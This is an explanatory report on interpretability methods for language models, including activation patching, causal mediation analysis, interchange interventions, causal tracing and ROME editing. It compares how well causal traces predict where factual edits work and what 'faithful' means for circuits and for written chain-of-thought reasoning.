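# Parametric faithfulness methods for language models: activation patching, attribution patching and causal tracing compared

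## What it means to test whether an internal state drives an output

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long chain of arithmetic. Anyone who has the model's files can record every intermediate result, but the recording does not show which results affect a given answer. In activation patching, a researcher tests this by copying an intermediate result from one run of the model into another and measuring how much the answer changes. In causal tracing, a version from 2022, the researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores single intermediate results to see which of them bring back the right answer. Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with an estimate from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each internal number changes, and so can cover a whole model at once. Parametric faithfulness, a term from 2025, is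 the degree to which the reasoning a model writes before its answer matches what its weights compute.

Interpreting any of this work requires knowing what a measured change in output proves about the computation behind it, and whether anyone can match the part of that computation that affected the output to a reasoning step a person could read.

### From a prompt to a score

The models in these studies are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. Every token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing models from the inside, express one layer as two additions:

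state after attention = state before + output of the attention heads

state after the layer = state after attention + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. For the current position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a key at every position so far. It then averages vectors called values, one from each of those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. The head multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which some papers call a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are called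 neurons.

An attention head can use information added by a head in an earlier layer. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that continues the pattern should predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, describes how a small two-layer transformer does this. A head in the first layer adds some information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, the query of a head in the second layer matches that trace, and the head copies C forward.

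After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers often skip that step and use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For a question about the Eiffel Tower, this could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Since both probabilities have the same divisor, the difference equals the natural logarithm of their ratio. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and each additional unit, called a nat, multiplies the ratio of right to wrong by about 2.7.

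The matrices hold the model's weights, or parameters, which training sets and which then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. A component is any part that a researcher can change by itself: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or the residual stream at one token and layer. The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier components contributed, so a researcher can easily replace one contribution with another. The result is harder to predict because later components apply nonlinear functions to the whole sum, so the effects of two changes need not add up.

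### Information that a model encodes and does not use

An older tool for looking inside a model is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a review is positive. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the activation by learned weights and adds a constant, and the result gives the class. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the activation contains information about the property.

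A probe's success in decoding information from an activation does not establish that the model relies on that information. Early work largely assumed that it does, as Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers*. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. The probe may have detected something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A flexible enough probe may learn to compute the property itself, so researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how well it predicts them. Even if the information is present, later layers may not use it, and no check on the probe can rule this out because the test involves nothing downstream of the activation.

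In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) searched a network for information about how two noun phrases related to each other. Using probes, they found this information at nearly every location they considered. But when they swapped activations between inputs, they found that only a few locations affected the output.

A more recent case concerns unstated constraints. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) uses 100 such scenarios, each in several versions. The Active version leaves the constraint implicit, the Removed version changes the scenario so that the constraint no longer applies, and the Explicit version adds a sentence stating the constraint to the Active one. Two open-weight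 models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered about three quarters of the Active prompts correctly and about 94% of the Explicit ones.

Li and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell Active from Removed prompts, using the residual stream at the last token. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 59.5% at the bottom of the model to 94.5% at layer 27. In GPT-OSS-20B, the best probe reached 88.0%, at layer 20. By this measure, both models encode whether the constraint applies, although the probes could also be using wording that the edited prompts share. The accuracy figures do not explain why the models still failed on a quarter of the Active prompts. Probe scores were also only weakly correlated with the models' preference for the right answer, with a rank correlation of 0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B.

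### Changing a state and comparing the answers

What the probe leaves out, an intervention supplies. A researcher changes one internal state, keeps the prompt, the weights and the measurement as they were, and lets the model finish its computation from there. States before the change stay the same. States after it do not, and should not, since their response carries the change to the output. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component on a prompt as a subtraction:

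effect = M(ordinary run) − M(run with the component's activation replaced)

Here M is a score such as the logit difference. The replacement may be zero, the average activation over many prompts, or the activation from a different prompt. Activation patching usually uses the last of these. A clean run uses the original prompt, a corrupted run uses an altered prompt, and a patched run is either of these with some activations replaced.

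For their own patch, Li and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of each Explicit prompt, at the layer where the probe had done best. They then wrote it over the same state in a run on the matching Active prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average gap between the right answer and the tempting wrong one from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap changed by −0.07 nats, well within the noise. The probe results had shown little of this difference, and the correlations had suggested the reverse, since the correlation was weaker in Qwen3-14B.

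The Qwen3-14B result is good evidence that something in the patched state drives the answer. It is weaker evidence that the constraint does, because the patch replaced the entire vector at that position, including whatever else it encodes. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower test that swaps only the part of the activation along the probe's direction. One control supports the claim that the constraint drives the answer. The same patch moved the gap on Removed prompts by only −0.84 nats, within the one-nat limit fixed in advance, so the Explicit state does not simply force one answer on every prompt. The null result in GPT-OSS-20B supports less than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only one layer and one token position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a patch across several layers might succeed.

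Researchers can also remove information from an internal state. In amnesic probing, a method from 2021, they delete the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and check whether the model's performance drops. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that the method's inventors found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to the task. Because any deletion might do some harm, they also ran a control that deletes the same number of random directions. The review adds that interventions in general should change only the factor in question, leave the rest as intact as possible, and test the outcome against a prediction of its direction. A missing effect still proves little by itself, because the model may encode the same information somewhere else and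 give the same answer after the deletion.

A model may use only some of the information that a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an attempt to separate the used information from the unused with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output substantially more than switching off the same number of random features or of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe.

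### What "faithful" refers to

Researchers who measure such effects usually want to make the further claim that some account of the model is faithful. "Faithful" refers to different properties in different papers, so readers can easily mistake a result about one property for a result about another.

In the broadest use of the term, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, contrasts this with plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks coherent and understandable to people. A plausible explanation can have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

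Work on circuits uses "faithful" more narrowly. A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour, such as the pair of attention heads that continues A B C A B with C. Researchers call a circuit faithful to the extent that the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it, by removing those contributions or replacing them with uninformative ones. Because this criterion concerns only outputs, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate states also match at each layer. For example, suppose one program multiplies by repeated addition and another looks up the product in a table. The second would be a behaviourally faithful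 explanation of the first, because their outputs match, but it would misdescribe how the first computes them.

Faithfulness also applies to written reasoning, or chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. This text looks like a report of the model's computation, but it may not be one. Many tests cut the text short, insert a mistake or replace it with filler, then check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) argues that these tests establish only contextual faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the text of the reasoning. If the answer stays the same after a researcher deletes a step, the model may have recovered the missing fact from its weights. If the answer follows an inserted mistake, the model may have relied on the edited text instead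 of the computation it would otherwise have done. Neither result shows whether the original step described what the model was doing.

### Changing weights and changing passing states

Tutek and colleagues use "parametric faithfulness" to mean the faithfulness of written reasoning to the model's parameters. To measure it, they write, "we have to intervene on model parameters". Their method makes a model unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then asks the question again. They cite a 2024 study that applied activation patching to written reasoning as the closest work to theirs, which suggests they see it as related to their framework but not part of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, also reserve "parametric" for tests that intervene on what a model has stored in its weights,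 and note that contextual and parametric tests can reach different conclusions about the same piece of reasoning.

Activation patching, attribution patching and causal tracing change, or estimate the effect of changing, the internal states a model computes while processing one prompt. They leave the weights unchanged, so the model behaves as before on the next prompt. They are parametric faithfulness methods only in the wider sense that they test what the weights compute from a prompt rather than how the answer depends on the written text. This report covers methods in both the strict and the wider sense, and "parametric faithfulness" without qualification means the strict sense.

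Patching activations and erasing knowledge from the weights can give different results without either test being wrong. Suppose a prompt states that a company has its headquarters in Oslo and then asks for the city, so the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Patching the activations at the word "Oslo" would probably change the output, while erasing any stored knowledge of the company from the weights might change nothing. If the prompt leaves the fact out, the model has to supply it from its weights, and erasing it should have a large effect on the answer. A change to the weights also applies to every other prompt, so before interpreting a changed answer, a researcher has to show that the edit did not make the model worse in general.

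## Causal mediation analysis and the first patching experiments, 2020 to 2021

Measuring a component's effect by comparing two runs adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique used in medicine and the social sciences. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. A trial that compares treated and untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, but not how much of it comes through the aspirin. Causal mediation analysis separates the part that passes through the aspirin (the mediator) from the rest.

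Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The treatment is an edit to the prompt, the outcome is a score computed from the model's output, and the mediator is a component such as an attention head. Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without the edit, and can set any component to any value during the run. In a medical trial, researchers can't observe how the same patient would have fared without the drug, so they have to compare groups and rely on assumptions about them.

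### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". They scored the output with a ratio:

y = P(pronoun that goes against the stereotype) / P(pronoun that fits it)

In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. After they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and y is about 13.1. They then define three effects of the edit:

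total effect = y(edited prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

direct effect = y(edited prompt, component held at its original value) / y(original prompt) − 1

indirect effect = y(original prompt, component set to its value under the edited prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

For the nurse prompt, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect is the effect of the edit when a component is held at its original activation. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the prompt and gives that component the activation it would have had with "man". This is activation patching, although Vig and colleagues did not use that name. They divided each prompt's effect by its original ratio, because that ratio varied so much between prompts, and then averaged over many prompts.

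### Gender bias in GPT-2

The main experiments used five sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. For the first experiment, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They patched neurons at the profession word, using "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector that a layer passes on. In the terms used above, these are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

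The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, against 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. Patching 4% of the neurons, chosen for their large individual effects, matched the effect of patching all of them. Most of these were in the embedding layer, where the model looks up each word's starting vector, and the layer after it. Their location is not very surprising, because the two prompts differ only in the profession word, and replacing the whole starting vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as editing the prompt.

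The experiment on attention heads is more informative because the model has to connect words. Vig and colleagues used sentences from existing tests of gender bias, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A natural continuation is "was caring" if "she" refers to the nurse, and "was screaming" if it refers to the farmer. They changed "she" to "he", then patched each head's attention weights at the pronoun. These weights set how much the head draws on each earlier word.

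A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. The three strongest heads seemed to have different roles. In an example sentence, one put most of its attention weight on the person who fits the stereotype for the pronoun, another on the words just after that person's mention, and the third on the other person.

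The ten heads match a net total effect, which many of the remaining heads reduced. For the main results on these sentences, Vig and colleagues also dropped every example with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones, leaving 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small. The average total effect was 0.249 for those 87 and 0.115 for all 160. The concentration in a few heads appeared across the GPT-2 sizes and in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text in sequence. In BERT-style models, which fill in blanks, whether it appeared depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

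A year later, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same analysis to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural ("athlete" and "athletes") and measured the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and right verb forms. Where the verb directly followed its subject, total effects ran from 1,000 to 5,000. The effects are this large because the measure multiplies the odds for the singular prompt by the odds for the plural one. For a single pair of prompts, a total effect of 1,000 means odds of roughly 32 to 1 in favour of the correct verb on each prompt.

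Finlayson and colleagues concluded from the indirect effects of neurons that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent, while XLNet has one. Calling these "mechanisms" is generous, because the evidence shows only a difference in which neurons carry the effect, not what those neurons compute. The results for attention heads were inconsistent. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still described whether grammatical constructions share attention heads as largely unexplored by causal methods.

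### The patching procedure

Nothing in the indirect effect is specific to pronouns or verbs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the general procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (clean) and "The Colosseum is in" (corrupted). It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations of all the components under study.
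2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the stored one.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Read the output and compare it with the outputs of the first two runs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other component.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per pair of prompts. Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, or corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of swapping in a different landmark.

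Taking the replacement activation from a real run has the advantage that the component holds a value the model produces on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction is more natural for neural networks than allowing arbitrary values. The patched run as a whole can still be one that no prompt would produce, because the replacement comes from one prompt and the surrounding activations come from another.

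To compare components, researchers usually put the result on a common scale:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the output score in that run. Suppose the score is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and that it is +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. Patching one head's clean activation into the Colosseum run raises the score to +2. The normalised effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75, which means the patch has moved the score three quarters of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one. "Paris" is now about 7 times as probable as "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt.

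The same fraction follows from Vig's definitions. For a single prompt, dividing the indirect effect by the total effect cancels the original ratio and leaves (patched − original) / (edited − original), with y as the score.

Values usually fall between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't limit them to that range. If the patch had lowered the score to −5, the effect would be −1/8. This can happen because some attention heads consistently push against the right answer, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Restoring the clean activation of such a head pushes "Paris" down. If a patch instead restores the activations that promote "Paris" but leaves the opposing head corrupted, the score can exceed that of the clean run. A patched score of +5 would give an effect of 9/8.

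The denominator is close to zero when the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts, which makes the effect arbitrarily large. The denominator is negative when the score is lower on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, and a higher effect then means a worse answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids the change of sign by dividing by the denominator's absolute value.

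### What an effect of 0.75 licenses

The example shows only that replacing this head's activation on the Colosseum prompt with its activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt moves the difference between these two logits three quarters of the way to its value on the Eiffel Tower prompt. It doesn't show that the head stores the locations of landmarks, or that it performs 75% of the computation behind the answer.

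The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both landmark prompts are in English, and both ask for a location. A component that handles only those things has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how other pairs isolate other properties. Patching between an English prompt about the Colosseum and its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. To find what determines which fact the model retrieves, a researcher can keep the Colosseum in both prompts and ask for its city in one and its country in the other. A large effect on one pair of landmarks does not guarantee a large effect on another, so researchers average over many pairs.

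The output measure matters just as much, because the same patch and model response can give different normalised effects. If a patch on the nurse prompt made "he" and "she" equally likely, the ratio y, which goes from 0.14 to 13.1, would be 1, giving a normalised effect of about 0.07. Measured by the logit difference between "he" and "she", which is the logarithm of the same ratio, the effect would be about 0.43.

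An intermediate effect is ambiguous even with a good measure. In the landmark example, a patch that removed the preference for "Rome" without adding anything in favour of "Paris" would bring the logit difference to zero, which is an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the score this way just by damaging the model, and they advise checking the two answers separately. At 0.75, the model favours "Paris" over "Rome", which is better evidence that the head carries something specific to the Eiffel Tower, though still not proof.

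### Why the effects of single components do not add up

If each component contributed a fixed share, the effects of patching them one at a time would sum to the effect of patching them all at once. Vig and colleagues checked this for neurons and found that the sums were far smaller than the joint effect. The last column below gives the joint effect as ln(1 + effect).

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons patched together | Joint effect as a logarithm |
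|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

They called this synergy, meaning that the neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may be synergy, but the measure alone could produce most of it. If two neurons each triple the ratio y, each has an effect of 2, while together they multiply it by nine, for an effect of 8. With thousands of neurons that each change the ratio slightly, the single effects would sum to roughly the logarithm of the joint change, and the last column is much closer to the sums. The comparison is rough, since these are averages over prompts and the same signal passes through neurons in every layer, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring cooperation between components from effects measured on a ratio scale.

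In other cases, the effects of individual patches fail to add up because of the model's structure. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two simple examples. Suppose a later component produces the right answer only if it receives clean input from both A and B. Patching either one alone into the corrupted run does nothing, so the two effects sum to 0, although patching both would restore the answer completely. If clean input from either one is enough, each patch restores the answer alone, and the effects sum to 2. Components in sequence also inflate the sum. When one head passes its result to another, patching the first also changes the second, so a sweep counts the same information twice.

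For attention heads, the individual effects summed to within about 11% of the joint effect in all five models. The total effect was also close to the direct effect plus the indirect effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model. They show that this equality is exact if changing a head's attention shifts y by the same amount whichever pronoun is in the prompt. Plotting the two shifts against each other for every head and example gave a slope of 1.04, with a fair amount of scatter (R² = 0.78). The effects probably add up this closely in part because they are small, since almost any smooth function is close to linear over a short range. The total effects here were around 1 or less, compared with roughly 100 or more for the professions. Larger effects may well add up less closely.

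### Interchange interventions

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the same operation in April 2020, the same month as Vig's paper, under the name "interchange intervention". While Vig and colleagues asked how much a component matters, Geiger and colleagues tested a stricter kind of claim by proposing an algorithm and predicting the model's answer after each swap.

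*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a later paper from the same line of work, gives a simple example. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one internal location holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3, the output is 6. If a researcher replaces the state at that location with its state on the input 4, 5, 6, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis. This way of matching swaps in a network to swaps in an algorithm became the basis of the theory of causal abstraction.

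The 2020 experiment tested a version of BERT trained to judge entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, and one sentence uses a more general word than the other, such as "plants" instead of "flowers". "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm works out the relation between the two words, then reverses it if "not" is present. If BERT stores the relation between the words at some location, swapping the activations there between two examples should flip the answer when their relations are opposite and leave it unchanged when they are the same.

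Probes could decode the relation from nearly all of the 36 locations that Geiger and colleagues considered, so probing did little to narrow the search. They tried random swaps at each location and chose the most promising one, which was in the third layer. There they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million.

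Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but the largest group contains under 4% of the examples and covers only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially" implements the algorithm. They added that larger groups may exist, because their search was not exhaustive and the model may store the relation in different places for different inputs.

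## Causal tracing and the search for where facts are stored, since 2022

The entailment experiment concerned two words that both appear in the input, but a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" does not contain its answer, so the model has to supply "Seattle" from its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find which part of the network does this. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. They concluded that certain layers store the fact, and tested this by rewriting the weights of one such layer.

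### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

For each fact, they ran GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they stored the activations at every token and layer and recorded the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and left the other tokens alone. The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's starting vectors on ordinary text.
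3. In the restoration run, they kept the noise but overwrote the state at one token and one layer with its clean value.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues measured this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples per fact. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. With a third as much noise, the answer changed so little that there was hardly anything to restore.

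Restoring the residual stream had large effects at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is expected because the model's prediction is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, many steps before the model outputs a city.

To find out which components produce this early effect, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored windows of ten adjacent layers at a time. Each share in the last column below is the effect divided by 18.6.

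| Restored activations | Token | Average rise in probability | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last of subject | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last of subject | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of subject | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last of prompt | 8.0 points | 43% |

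Some individual facts did not follow the average pattern. When the subject was "Windows Media Player" and the answer "Microsoft", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the word "Electric" had little effect. Traces of two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), looked broadly similar, although attention in the first layers had a larger effect in these models.

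Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early effect depends on the MLP layers. They restored a clean state at the last subject token while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. A clean state from a low layer therefore helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, while a state from a higher layer already contains their contribution.

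### From restoring a state to storing a fact

This is good evidence that the middle MLP layers compute something from the subject that the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues went further and proposed that these layers store the fact. They hypothesized that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs memorized properties of it, that these outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

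Causal tracing alone can't establish that the traced layers store a fact. It restores activations, which last for one run, while a stored fact has to be in the weights. The traced layers might also contribute less than the whole fact. For example, they might identify "Space Needle" as a famous American tower while later components supply the city, and restoring their outputs would still bring back "Seattle".

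To test the hypothesis on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key is the vector of neuron activations that W receives, and the value is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds in three steps:

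1. It computes a key k for the subject by averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token over a small set of texts that end with "Space Needle".
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value v that, as the layer's output at that token, leads the model to answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
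3. It changes W so that the key k returns v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C measures how the entries of keys vary together in Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps k to Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other key k′, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times the ratio uᵀk′/uᵀk, so it barely changes for keys that have little in common with k.

On 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset built for this purpose, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the right answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but it reduced the score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

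Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits around layer 18, close to the peak of the average trace, generalised best to paraphrases. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

The agreement is impressive, but a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a new fact strongly enough to determine the output, not that the old fact was stored there. Edits at several different layers could each change the output, so success at one is weak evidence of where the original fact came from. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) asks more generally how much such edits support a claim about location.

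### Does a trace predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged across many facts, both the causal trace and the success of edits peak in the middle layers. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, it should also predict which layer to edit for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

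For each fact, they computed a tracing effect at every layer by restoring five adjacent MLP layers and taking the highest effect at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, for nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

In GPT-J, the tracing effect for many facts peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, normally edit the model between layers 4 and 9. Edits at layer 6 nevertheless had an average rewrite score of 99%. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite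 scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those last two figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at layer 28, which left tracing little to predict. Other results in the same study are harder to explain by a ceiling effect. On paraphrases of the edited prompts, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also considered that a fact might be spread so widely that every edit changes part of it, so they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts.

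They then looked for a link between tracing and editing using different editing tasks. The original task inserts a falsehood, whereas causal tracing recovers a truth, so they designed four tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely. Each row of the table gives the result for the editing method, out of four, that showed the largest contribution from tracing. In the examples, the prompt asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

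| Editing task | Variance explained by layer | Added by tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer ("Sweden") | 75.6% | 0.2 points |
| Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Erase the true answer ("Spain") | 64.3% | 0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more probable | 42.4% | 1.1 points |
| Make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject | 63.4% | 3.2 points |

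The last task uses the same noisy input and target as causal tracing, and tracing helped most there. Even so, choosing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the trace worked better than using the trace to choose one. The erasure result is perhaps the most damaging, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with removing it.

### What tracing can still show

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing finds where information about the answer is present as the model processes a prompt, while an editor needs to know where a change would best override that information. They did not conclude that the traces were wrong. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because layers add to a shared residual stream, a strong enough contribution from one layer could outweigh those of five or ten others.

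That is close to the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store any fact. If the conjecture is right, nobody should expect a fact's trace to show which middle layer is best to edit. But it doesn't explain why ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are not middle layers. It is also unclear whether layers are so interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT as showing that exchanging layers changes a model's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps badly damage performance.

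Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token. Edits there do work better on average than edits at other tokens. This comparison is between averages, as they acknowledge, and testing token positions fact by fact would give stronger evidence. They also point out that traces show large effects for both attention and MLP layers, and that only editing experiments established that MLP weights are the better ones to change.

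### What the noise and the window contribute

Even this more modest finding depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" doesn't reveal components that treat the two landmarks alike. Adding noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark, so the same components can have a large effect. But the noisy vectors don't correspond to any words, so the model processes input unlike anything in its training.

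Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different subject in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts with different answers. They restored a window of five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

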